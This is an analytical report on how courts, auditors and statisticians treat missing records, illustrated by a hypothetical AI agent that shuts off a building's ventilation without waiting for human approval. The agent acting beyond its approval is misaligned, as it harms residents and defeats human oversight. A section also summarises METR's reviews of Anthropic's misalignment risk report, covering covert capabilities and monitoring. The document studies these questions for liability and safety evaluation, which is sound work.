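Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that she also argued Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He said the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive covered parts of the problem.

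Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already answered this point in an interview. He said that fines under the Act punish a company without compensating the victim, and that the directive's withdrawal leaves victims to prove fault and causation, which is difficult. He is right about the limits of the existing rules, at least for claims against a company that only uses an AI system. Opinions differ on whether a new EU law should fill that gap. Wagner (2026), a Berlin law professor, wrote in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag, that the EU was right to abandon the directive. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* describes a study for Parliament that concluded that both directives were inadequate for high-risk AI and that the EU should create strict liability instead.

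### How the Product Liability Directive works

The EU did adopt a presumption about missing evidence in another law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. Products include software, and the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to carry out the directive, confirms that this covers AI systems.

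The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible and asks for disclosure, the defendant must hand over relevant evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal". The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.

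If the defendant fails to comply, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume that the product was defective. This presumption covers the defect as a whole, not just one omitted step, so it goes further than section 630h of the German Civil Code and is closer to Florida's Valcin presumption. The claimant must still prove the damage. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes causation once the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically produces.

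A claimant can also obtain a presumption of defect against a manufacturer that has disclosed everything it has:

- Article 10(2)(b) applies if the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement, and that the requirement was meant to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred.
- Article 10(2)(c) applies if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.
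- Article 10(4) applies if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The court can presume causation in the same way.

Article 10(5) lets the defendant rebut any of these presumptions, so a company that has refused to disclose a log can still try to prove that its product was safe.

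The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which has no disclosure rule. Member states have until 9 December to write the new rules into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, and those of Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along. Seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

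These delays matter to claimants because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, the resident could not invoke Article 10 directly against the software firm, but the courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

### A ventilation log withheld, deleted or never made

In the ventilation case, the directive would help the resident's claim against the software firm. It would not normally apply to the property company, unless that company had developed the agent for its own use or substantially modified it. The resident would also focus on the agent rather than the employee, arguing that the agent was defective because it could cut off someone's air without waiting for approval. The log could show whether the agent asked for approval and whether it waited.

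No court has applied the new rules yet, so their effect on a missing log is a matter of legal interpretation.

If the software firm has the log and withholds it, the resident can still show that the agent controlled the fans, that the fans stopped and that bad air caused the injury. That should make the claim plausible, so the firm has to disclose the log or face the presumption of a defect. An agent that wrongly stops the ventilation would be expected to cause bad air, so the presumption of causation probably applies too. If the property company holds the log, the resident will have trouble getting it, because Article 9 binds only the parties to the lawsuit. Wagner likewise finds no right to disclosure from third parties.

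If the firm has deleted the log, the date of deletion matters. A firm that deletes it after the resident has requested it in court has clearly failed to disclose it. If the firm's system deleted the log on schedule months before anyone complained, the firm no longer has it at its disposal, so Article 10(2)(a) probably does not apply. The hardest case is deletion after the injury but before the lawsuit. Article 9 contains no duty to preserve evidence, and the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order preservation at that stage, was abandoned. The resident would therefore have to rely on national rules about destroyed evidence. A surviving backup would change the answer because the firm could still retrieve the log.

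Article 10(2)(a) probably does not apply to a log that nobody made, because a firm cannot disclose what never existed, and such a log is hard to describe as "at the defendant's disposal". *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) compares the Danish and Finnish drafts, which support this reading. Denmark would let courts order a defendant to create new documents, but only by compiling or organising information it already has. Finland would limit such orders to how existing evidence is presented. Neither draft would let a court treat an approval log as withheld if the software never produced one.

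The narrower reading, that the rule covers only a refusal to disclose, seems the better one. The lawmakers had the expert group's proposal available and chose words that cover only the refusal. The best argument for the opposite reading is the rule's purpose. The expert group put absent and withheld logs side by side, and a firm that records nothing should not be better off than one that records honestly and then refuses to disclose. Freeman and colleagues and Reed Smith discuss how far a defendant must rework information it holds, but neither discusses a log that was never made.

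A missing log fits more naturally under Article 10(2)(b). In the directive's preamble, one example of a breach of safety requirements is a product that lacks the means to log its operation when EU or national law requires them. This strongly supports the claimant, although a preamble guides the interpretation of the articles and cannot override them. A defendant could still object that a logging rule is meant to help investigate accidents, not to prevent lung injuries. But one purpose of the AI Act's logging rule is to help people identify risks while the system is running, which weakens that objection.

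Even so, the resident would first need a law that required the logging. The AI Act probably does not require it for this agent, and the property company's handbook is not a law. If a law required only that the product be capable of logging, a product whose logger was down that night may comply fully, unlike one that cannot log. Deleting logs too early may breach the provider's duty to keep them, but Article 10(2)(b) concerns the product's compliance, not the provider's.

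Article 7 of the directive treats a product that lacks legally required safety as defective, while Article 10(2)(b) only presumes that it is. Wagner points out that these provisions conflict and expects the EU's Court of Justice to resolve this. If a logger is missing, the ruling would determine whether the manufacturer may still prove that its product was safe, but it would not settle causation. Bad air is not a typical result of failing to keep a log, so the resident would still need to connect the injury to some other fault in the agent.

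The resident may have a stronger case without relying on the missing log. An agent that stops the ventilation while people are asleep may have malfunctioned obviously enough for Article 10(2)(c). Failing that, Article 10(4) could help if the agent's behaviour is too complex to reconstruct. The missing log would then help explain why proof is difficult, but the resident would still need other evidence that a defect is likely.

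### The case for making the holder of the evidence pay

The strongest support for these rules comes from lawsuits in which the claimant could not get access to the system. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, examined disputes over AI and other automated systems and found that in many of them, someone who asks for access has to show why it is necessary, but often cannot do so without seeing the system first. The company can also refuse because the material is secret or too costly to produce. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof" because private companies control the evidence.

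Their clearest figures concern TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and in 21 of them the court declined to order disclosure.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a 2015 California case, the court refused to make the developer of a DNA analysis program disclose its source code. The court thought the defendant could assess the program from published descriptions of its method, expert testimony and validation studies. Much of that evidence came from the developer, who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

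A New Jersey court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. It noted that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and it granted the defence access to the code. The defence could also cite a similar program called FST, whose code a federal court had earlier ordered disclosed. An audit of that code found a design choice that was not apparent from the published method and could overstate the likelihood of guilt. No one could have cited this example if the earlier court had accepted a general description of how FST worked.

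These findings make a good case for penalising a company that refuses access, but a weaker one for penalising a company that has no log. In the TrueAllele disputes, the code existed and its owner would not show it. Nor do 21 refusals mean that the program was wrong in 21 cases. The disputes also concern only one forensic program, so the proportion may not hold for injuries caused by AI agents.

Cen and colleagues recognise that evidence can disappear, since a company may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version that caused the harm. The claimant may also lack the money, computing power or expertise to use the evidence it receives. They propose that courts judge requests for access by relevance, proportionality and whether a reasonable alternative exists. For example, a claimant who cannot inspect a model might learn as much from its logs and from running enough queries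 on it. This approach would be useful in the ventilation case, where the resident may need to test the agent but has no obvious need for all of its code.

Article 9 eases this problem because it requires only a plausible claim. The resident can probably meet that test with medical records and the times the fans stopped. A rejected job applicant who suspects an AI system of bias may have much less evidence, and the directive in any case mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data.

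### What defendants object to

Companies most readily object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Source code, training data and safety tests can be valuable to a competitor, and a defendant may have to choose between revealing them and accepting a presumption that its product is defective. Article 9 partly addresses this by letting courts order measures to keep the material confidential. Wagner wants German law to go further and create an in camera procedure, in which a court examines sensitive evidence in private. Such protections would limit who sees the log, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it entirely.

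Privacy is harder to deal with, because the people in the logs may have nothing to do with the lawsuit. In the *New York Times* case against Microsoft and OpenAI, the privacy of ordinary users became an argument against access to their logs. The objection applies even more to creating logs, as the expert group accepted in the case of the doll. An approval log for a ventilation system is less troubling, since it needs to record little more than a time, an action and an employee's name.

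The German government expects the disclosure rules to cost companies nationwide a total of about €26,000 a year in court proceedings, not counting damages, and to leave their regular compliance costs unchanged. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, pointed to the financial burden on manufacturers, particularly component makers. Reed Smith adds that disclosure could reach advice from companies' in-house lawyers, which many member states do not protect as confidential. Wagner dismisses complaints that the new rules will stifle innovation and feed a lawsuit industry, arguing that companies should have raised them while the EU was still negotiating the directive.

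The most serious objection is that a manufacturer may have to pay although nobody has shown that its product was defective. The right of rebuttal answers this well if the manufacturer is withholding a log, because it can disclose the log and let the court judge the contents. It works much less well if the log never existed. A software firm would then have to prove from test results and the behaviour of similar agents that its product worked properly on a particular night, and an honest firm could fail. The expert group accepted that risk for technology that ought to have kept logs. The directive imposes it in fewer cases, when there is a breach of mandatory safety rules or other evidence of a defect, so the injured person bears more of the uncertainty.

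## The view that a gap proves nothing by itself

A German doctor who loses a patient's file has to prove that the treatment took place. American federal courts treat a company that carelessly loses an electronic log much more leniently. The judge can't tell a jury that the lost log would have hurt the company without a finding that the company meant to keep it from the other side. Auditors also don't treat a gap as proof of an omission, but their reason is that a true claim can lack evidence.

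### What a US court must find first

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since 1 December 2015, covers the loss of electronically stored information. Older case law still governs paper and physical objects, such as a crashed car. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains the rule clause by clause. A judge has to make several findings in turn, and the rule provides no remedy if any of them is missing.

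Suppose the employee's approval in the ventilation case was once in the property company's system and is now gone. The loss can count against the company only if it had a duty to preserve the entry, which arises when a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. If the system deletes entries after a day, and nobody connects the resident's illness with the fans until a week later, the entry was gone before any duty arose. A statute or company policy that required the entry to be kept can help the resident, but it does not establish this duty by itself. Ignoring a policy that staff normally followed may suggest intent, and if a retention law exists to protect people like the resident, a court may find that the lawsuit was foreseeable.

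The rule also applies only if the information is lost. If the software firm still has a copy, the resident gets that copy but no further remedy under the rule.

Next, the company must have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the entry. Whether it acted in good faith or with malice does not matter at this stage. The rule does not require perfection, and a flood may excuse a company, but courts expect more from an organisation experienced in litigation. The rule applies only to parties to the lawsuit, although a party can be responsible for records that someone else stores. Courts have sanctioned a party whose data was deleted because it stopped paying the firm that held it. A property company whose contract lets it download the agent's logs from the software firm might therefore be responsible for their loss.

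Finally, the entry must be impossible to restore or replace through further disclosure. A backup would restore it, and a phone record together with a text message from the employee might replace it.

If all these conditions hold and the loss has harmed the resident's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". These can include letting the resident tell the jury about the loss, barring the company from presenting certain evidence, or even treating particular facts as established. The rule does not specify who must prove the harm, which is awkward, because nobody can read the missing entry to see how much it mattered.

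A judge may impose the harshest measures only after finding that the company intended to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation. The judge may then presume that the entry was unfavourable, instruct the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the company. The resident does not have to show harm separately. In a paper on this clause, the lawyer Allman (2024) interprets it as requiring specific intent. A manager who remembers an automatic deletion timer and lets it run, hoping it will get rid of the log, has that intent, but one who forgets about the timer does not.

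### Why carelessness is not enough

Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether losing evidence through carelessness could justify an adverse inference. In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), a dispute over emails on backup tapes, the Second Circuit in New York held that negligence could be enough, because each party should bear the risk of its own negligence. Several other circuits took a similar view. People who defend the presumption in medical law reason similarly.

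The committee that drafted the 2015 rule rejected *Residential Funding* by name. In its explanatory note, it argued that someone who destroys evidence to keep it out of court probably expects it to hurt their case, so the destruction suggests that the evidence was unfavourable. Losing evidence through carelessness doesn't support the same inference, because the lost information could have favoured either side, including the side that lost it. An adverse inference might then tip the trial in a way the information never would have.

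This argument is persuasive about what a lost document contained. It is less persuasive if companies that are careless with their logs also tend to be careless with their approvals, because even an accidental loss would then be a weak sign of trouble. It also does not address the question in *Valcin*, where the Supreme Court of Florida was deciding who should lose the case if nobody could tell what the surgeon had done.

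The obvious complaint about the 2015 rule is that intent is hard to prove. The company knows why the log disappeared, but the resident usually has to argue from circumstances, such as that the deletion came the day after a lawyer's letter, or that staff kept every other log. The National Law Review reports that some courts have continued to impose severe sanctions when the evidence of intent was only circumstantial or the party was only grossly negligent. Proving intent from circumstances is reasonable, since few people write down that they are destroying evidence, but the decisions based on gross negligence are much harder to reconcile with the rule.

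The change affects ordinary cases such as *Resendez v. Smith's Food & Drug Centers*, decided in Nevada in March 2015, in which a grocery chain had lost the video of a customer's fall. The chain argued that the world is imperfect and employees do not always follow policy. The judge called this a "cavalier disregard" of its duties, because the chain had known ten days after the accident that the customer had a lawyer. The judge gave the jury an adverse inference instruction. To give that instruction today, a judge would need evidence that the chain meant to deprive the customer of the video. Without that evidence, the customer could still ask to tell the jury that the chain had lost the video.

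### The lost hospital file in Gauteng

On 28 May 2026, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal took a similar view of the innocent loss of records. The case began with a caesarean in April 2016. The mother bled so heavily that the surgeons removed her uterus to save her life, and she sued the province that ran the hospital. By the trial, most of her file was missing. The maternity register, the intensive-care book and the theatre book survived, but none recorded the cause of the bleeding.

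Koen (2026), writing for a unanimous appeal court in *MEC for Health of the Gauteng Provincial Government v C B M*, held that the trial court was wrong to infer that the missing records would have supported the plaintiff. A senior doctor had testified that a diligent search had failed to find the file, the province had explained the loss in an affidavit, and nobody suggested that the hospital was hiding anything. The loss made proof harder for both sides, so the trial court should have treated it as "a neutral factor".

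The patient still won. The court rejected her main argument, that the hospital had waited too long to operate, and laboratory tests had ruled out infection. That left either a mistake during the operation or a uterus that had failed to contract for natural reasons. Only the two surgeons could know which it was, so the court accepted less evidence than usual from the patient. The province did not call the surgeons as witnesses and never said they were unavailable. The court found that a surgical mistake was the most likely cause on the evidence it had, and the province had offered nothing to rebut that.

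A company that accidentally lost the approval entry in the ventilation case would be in a similar position. The missing entry would not count against it, but the company would be unwise to keep the employee from testifying.

The judgment is weakest in its claim that both sides suffered equally, because the hospital had two surgeons who might remember the operation, while the patient had been under general anaesthetic. Koen in effect corrected for this by holding the surgeons' absence against the province, but that step is also flawed. The court reasoned, without giving a figure, that a caesarean is statistically very unlikely to end in a hysterectomy unless someone makes a culpable mistake. Even if such hysterectomies are rare, most of them could still have natural causes. The useful figure would be the share that follow a mistake, and the province's expert, when asked whether there had been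 any mismanagement, had found it difficult to say.

### The deleted ChatGPT logs

The best-known dispute over missing AI records is the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, which other publishers later joined. The publishers want ChatGPT's conversation logs because these could show how the chatbot used their articles. Cen and colleagues list the case as a dispute over what a developer must retain, including output logs, training data and old versions of a model. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended that autumn.

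On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that the publishers also cite an OpenAI employee's recent testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier claims. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the reporters. The judge does not appear to have ruled, so these are still allegations.

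Rule 37(e) does not cover the accusation about the search tools, because nothing was lost. If the accusation is true, the judge can use other powers, such as the power to penalize false answers to requests for evidence. The rule does cover the deleted logs. OpenAI has been a defendant since late 2023, so it must have had some duty to preserve evidence from then on, although the parties can argue about whether that duty extended to millions of strangers' conversations.

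The publishers may find it harder to show that the deleted logs can't be replaced. They might be able to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles from a large sample of the surviving conversations. That estimate would be misleading if the deleted conversations were different, for example because people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall were more likely to delete their chats. To obtain an adverse inference, the publishers would also have to show that OpenAI deleted logs to keep them out of the case, and OpenAI could answer that it was honouring its users' privacy settings.

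### Records that nobody made

Rule 37(e) is little help when a record never existed. It covers information that a party should have preserved and that "is lost", and the committee wrote that it did not intend the rule to create a new duty to preserve, let alone a duty to log. In the version of the ventilation case where the software had no place to enter an approval, the resident could not get an adverse inference under the rule. A company that logs nothing thus avoids the inquiry it would face if it kept logs and lost one.

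A missing entry in a working log is different from a lost record. If the property company's system was running that night and recorded everything else the agent did but shows no approval, the log is intact and can be used as evidence. Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use the absence of an entry in a regularly kept record to show that something did not happen, unless the circumstances make the record untrustworthy. When an electronic document has been lost, however, American courts will not tell a jury to assume it was unfavorable to the party that lost it unless that party acted in bad faith.

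### The presumption that US audit regulators dropped

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, came close to making the medical saying a rule. In November 2003 it proposed a standard for the records auditors keep of their own work. The draft borrowed from a California statute and included a rebuttable presumption that undocumented work had not been done.

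The board received 38 comment letters on the draft, and the appendix to PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) explains why the board dropped the presumption. Some commenters feared that courts and other regulators would treat it as a rule of evidence, and thought a professional standard should not decide in advance how much weight a court gives to evidence. Others pointed out that an auditor could not rebut the presumption by oral explanation alone, which might make it impossible to rebut in practice. Commenters also complained about having to write down every conversation.

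The board removed the presumption, but auditors gained less than they might have hoped. The same revision changed the duty to document from "should" to "must", so a missing document is itself a violation. The board also still requires "persuasive other evidence" that the work was done, and oral explanation still does not suffice, though it may clarify written evidence. For an auditor facing a PCAOB inspection, the result is close to a presumption, but the board now says only that missing documentation "casts doubt as to whether the necessary work was done", rather than asserting that it was not done.

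PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, sets out what an auditor must do when the files leave doubt about the work. If other evidence shows that the work was sufficient, the auditor considers what to add to the file, and any addition must state its date, its writer's name and the reason for it. If the auditor cannot show that the work was sufficient, a separate standard on deficient audits applies. Neither case requires anyone to decide whether the auditor skipped the work.

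A reviewer who treated the missing ventilation approval this way would accept a phone record together with a text message, but not the employee's memory alone. The South African court would have wanted to hear from her. The difference makes sense, because a court can cross-examine her under oath, whereas an inspector works mainly from the files. The board also advises that a signed-off checklist should generally not be the only documentation that a procedure was performed, and the same caution applies to a bare approval click.

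### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When the evaluation group METR reviewed a risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it distinguished between whether a claim was true and how well it was supported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, poses little risk of catastrophic harm. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims concern monitoring and further safeguards.

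Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

An investigator can find a safety record missing and still judge a system safe, because other evidence may support that judgement. For example, a building inspector might find no evidence that anyone approves an agent's decisions to shut off the fans, but still think the residents are safe because the fans can be off for an hour without harm. The inspector would have to reconsider if the agent learned to keep the fans off all night.

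Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. "Inadequate" is therefore a judgment of the case Anthropic had written down, and the company may have had better evidence elsewhere. Another limit of the review is that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more specific than a finding of inadequate support, and METR probably needed the extra access to reach it.

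An unsupported claim can also be fixed. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the text.

### Proof drills

An organisation can look for such weaknesses before anyone is hurt. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on technology governance, proposes a regular exercise in which staff reconstruct one recent decision that an AI system influenced. They have a set time to produce a small file that an outsider can follow, and Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work.

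The file has to show what went into the system, what came out and what people did about it, all with timestamps. It must identify the model version, instructions and settings in force, and give the sources of the important inputs. It must also name the person responsible for reviewing the case and record any changes made afterwards. Failure to produce the file is "not proof of wrongdoing". Bouzoukas would treat it as a weak control, assign someone to fix it and run the test again.

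In the ventilation case, a drill would have taken an afternoon. Staff would have picked one of last month's shut-offs, looked for the approval and perhaps discovered that the software had nowhere to record one. Drills partly make up for what Rule 37(e) leaves out, because they reveal missing records as readily when nobody made them as when somebody lost them.

A drill that tests one case is a small sample, though. If one approval in ten goes unrecorded and the company picks cases at random, a single drill has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. Twelve monthly drills have about a 72 percent chance of finding at least one gap. A company that picks its own cases will tend to pick tidy ones, so the examiner should choose them. A retest shows only that the repaired system works now, and it cannot recover records missing from the night of the injury.

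### Who decides whether the system may run

The lawsuit over the resident's injury may take years, but the agent will run the fans again tomorrow night unless someone stops it. The building manager can't decide whether to stop it just from a finding that the approvals are unsupported. Bouzoukas's essay covers repair and retesting, but not whether the system may operate in the meantime. METR was more helpful to a decision-maker because it gave a best guess about the risk as well as a verdict on the evidence.

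Without such a guess, a company has to rely on a default rule. If it keeps running every system that nobody has shown to be dangerous, missing records work in a system's favour, and the company with the worst records is the least likely to have a system shut down. If it stops every system that nobody has shown to be safe, it will shut down many harmless ones, some of which protect people.

The company has an easy solution for the fans, since it can make the software wait for an approval. Anthropic has no equally easy solution for models that it already uses widely. METR's reassurance about those models also rested mainly on what they could not yet do, so it will weaken as new models become more capable, unless Anthropic can supply the missing evidence that they are aligned.

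## The view that a gap is evidence to be weighed

German medical law presumes that an unrecorded step was not taken, while American federal courts refuse to presume anything from a careless loss of records. A statistician would want to know how reliably the records were kept before doing either. A missing entry is weak evidence that an employee never gave an approval if she notes her approvals in a notebook and forgets about one in three, but it is strong evidence if software records them and misses only one in a hundred.

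Statisticians call missingness informative when the absence of a value reveals something about that value or the outcome. How much it reveals depends on the process that makes, keeps and loses the records, so an investigator has to study that process as well as the records themselves.

### Rubin's three mechanisms

The standard vocabulary for missing data goes back to the statistician Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Textbooks now distinguish three such processes, or mechanisms. Suppose the property company requires the employee to enter "approved" or "not approved" on a form for every shut-off, and some forms are blank.

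- **Missing completely at random.** The blanks have nothing to do with the shut-offs. For example, a network fault wipes one form in fifty, whatever it contains. The remaining forms are a fair sample of them all.
- **Missing at random.** The blanks depend on something the investigator can see, but not otherwise on the missing answer. Say the employee handles night requests by telephone and leaves half of those forms blank, whether or not she approved, while her daytime forms are nearly always complete. An investigator who knows the shift can compare nights with nights.
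- **Missing not at random.** The blanks depend on the missing answer itself, even among shut-offs that look alike in every visible respect. The employee might leave the form blank when she did not approve, because writing "not approved" would invite questions.

The names are confusing, since data "missing at random" can follow an obvious pattern. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that the names do not all date from the 1976 paper, which never mentioned "missing completely at random". They also found that later authors used "missing at random" in two senses. Some applied it only to the gaps that occurred, but most applied it to every pattern of gaps that could have occurred.

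Chance alone rarely explains a gap. Beaulieu-Jones, Lavage and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records*, studied 602,366 patients of a Pennsylvania health system. They trained software to predict, from a patient's other results, whether a given laboratory test would be on file. The software did little or no better than guessing for only 38 of the 143 tests.

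The same field can be empty for very different reasons. *Listening to the Silence* (George, Luchenski and colleagues, 2017) describes a London workshop on unrecorded medical information, where participants mentioned changes of doctor, clinicians' individual habits, the transfer of paper notes to computers, and patients' unwillingness to disclose sexually transmitted disease. A botched transfer may lose entries regardless of what they contain, but when a patient hides an infection, the entry is missing because of what it would have contained.

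### Why the data cannot settle the mechanism

An investigator can partly test whether forms are missing completely at random. If blanks are much more common at night, for example, they are not random in this sense. *Testing the Missing Completely at Random Assumption for Functional Data* (2025) describes Roderick Little's 1988 test as arguably the most prominent formal test. Passing such a test proves little, because the blanks could still depend on the missing answers themselves.

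The choice between "at random" and "not at random" is harder. Suppose that of 100 forms, 76 are marked "approved", 4 are marked "not approved" and 20 are blank. If the employee forgets to fill in a fifth of her forms regardless of the answer, about 19 of the 20 blanks were approvals. If she always fills in the form when she approves and usually leaves it blank when she does not, none of the blanks were approvals. Both explanations fit the forms on file equally well, and would still do so with ten thousand more forms in the same proportions.

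Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that this problem is general. They take any model in which data are missing not at random, keep what it predicts about the visible data, and replace the part about the hidden data with one that satisfies "missing at random". The two models make the same predictions about the visible data, so those data cannot favour either one.

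Their example is a survey taken a month before Slovenia's independence plebiscite, in which many people answered "don't know". Counting every missing answer as "no" put the share who would turn out and vote for independence at 69.4%, and counting every one as "yes" put it at 90.4%. Rubin and colleagues had earlier estimated 88.3% and 89.2% with models that assumed the answers were missing at random, and 78.2% with a model that did not. The actual result was 88.5%.

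The "missing at random" assumption did well there, but it took a national vote to show that. Undecided voters are also a poor guide to employees who may have something to hide. In an AI incident, outside evidence about some of the blanks, such as telephone records, would serve the same purpose as the vote. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues likewise say that nobody can prove the observed values are a random sample without measuring some of the missing ones.

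Without such evidence, the investigator has to argue from how people and machines produce the records. In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translate the "missing at random" assumption into conditions on causes, so an analyst has to defend specific mechanisms. They also warn against adjusting for every available variable. In their study of changes in sexual identity among Stockholm residents, adjusting for income appeared to bias the estimated effects toward zero. By the same reasoning, an investigator should usually adjust for the work shift, which can affect both approvals and paperwork. But adjusting for whether a manager later flagged the file could create a false association between approvals and paperwork, because both influence flagging.

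Many approval logs have no entry for "not approved". An analyst who assumed that the blanks in such a log were missing at random would fill in every blank as an approval, because every recorded answer is an approval. Mathur and colleagues rule out this inference by requiring that every possible value have some chance of appearing in the data.

*A multi-step approach to managing missing data* (Cesare and Were, 2022) describes the same kind of record in Kenyan HIV clinics. Staff had recorded a change of drug regimen at 1,375 visits but had never recorded "no change". The researchers filled in "no" for 386,984 visits where the patient was on treatment and no change had been reported. Filling in "no" this way is sensible for an unusual event but would be less safe for a routine approval.

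### When the time of a blood test matters more than the result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, measured how much information record-keeping patterns can carry. They took 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005 and checked whether the records showed them alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 kinds of laboratory test, they compared how well the result predicted survival with how well the timing did, adjusting for age, sex and race. Timing meant the hour and day of the week when a doctor ordered the test and, for patients who had it twice, the time between the two tests.

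For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a patient had the test at all was associated with survival. Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others typical of a routine check-up. The overall survival rate was 95.0%, and it was 92.9% among patients with a white blood cell count on file. That implies about 96% among patients without one, so a missing count slightly raised a patient's estimated chance of survival.

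Of the 174 tests whose timing or result helped predict survival, timing was the better predictor for 118. Of the patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their counts were abnormal, with survival of 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. This is because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

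The comparison of 174 tests used pairs of consecutive tests, so the interval between them counted as timing. When the researchers used one test per patient, the test result was the best single predictor slightly more often than the timing. They also deliberately kept their models simple, and some of the time-of-day effect may be biological.

The study by Agniel and colleagues has a more basic limit for an incident investigator, because they did not examine how often staff do something and fail to record it. They took a blank to mean that nobody had ordered the test, and asked what that revealed about the patient. Their findings do show that a blank can be evidence for or against a claim, depending on why people make entries. If a building's log lists only the shut-offs that an agent made without approval, an empty log suggests that the employee did approve.

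### From a gap to a probability

An investigator needs three numbers to work out how likely it is that the employee approved, given that no approval is on file. Let p be the probability that she approved, judged before anyone looks for the record. Let s be the probability that an approval would be on file if she approved, and f the probability that one would be on file if she did not, perhaps because a colleague added it afterwards.

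The file can lack an approval because she approved and no record survived, which has probability p(1 − s). It can also lack one because she did not approve and nobody made a false entry, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives the chance that she approved, given the gap:

P(taken | no record) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. An invented example has 1,000 shut-offs like the one in the ventilation case, with p = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The employee approves 900 and does not approve 100. Of the 100 unapproved shut-offs, 10 have a false approval on file and 90 have nothing.

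With handwritten notes and s = 0.7, she approved another 270 shut-offs that have no record. That makes 360 gaps, and she approved the shut-off in 270 of them, or 75%. The gap has lowered the probability of approval from 90%, but approval is still the much more likely explanation.

With automatic logs and s = 0.99, only 9 approved shut-offs lack a record. She therefore approved the shut-off in 9 of the 99 gaps, or about 9%.

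Now suppose that the automatic logger is down 5% of the time, whatever the employee does. It then misses 50 of the 1,000 shut-offs, including 45 that she approved. Together with the ordinary misses, about 54 approved shut-offs and 90 unapproved ones have no record, so the probability that an unrecorded shut-off was approved rises from 9% to about 37%.

The investigator should therefore find out whether the logger was running that night. If it was, the probability goes back to 9%. If it was down, the gap is not evidence, and the probability stays at 90%.

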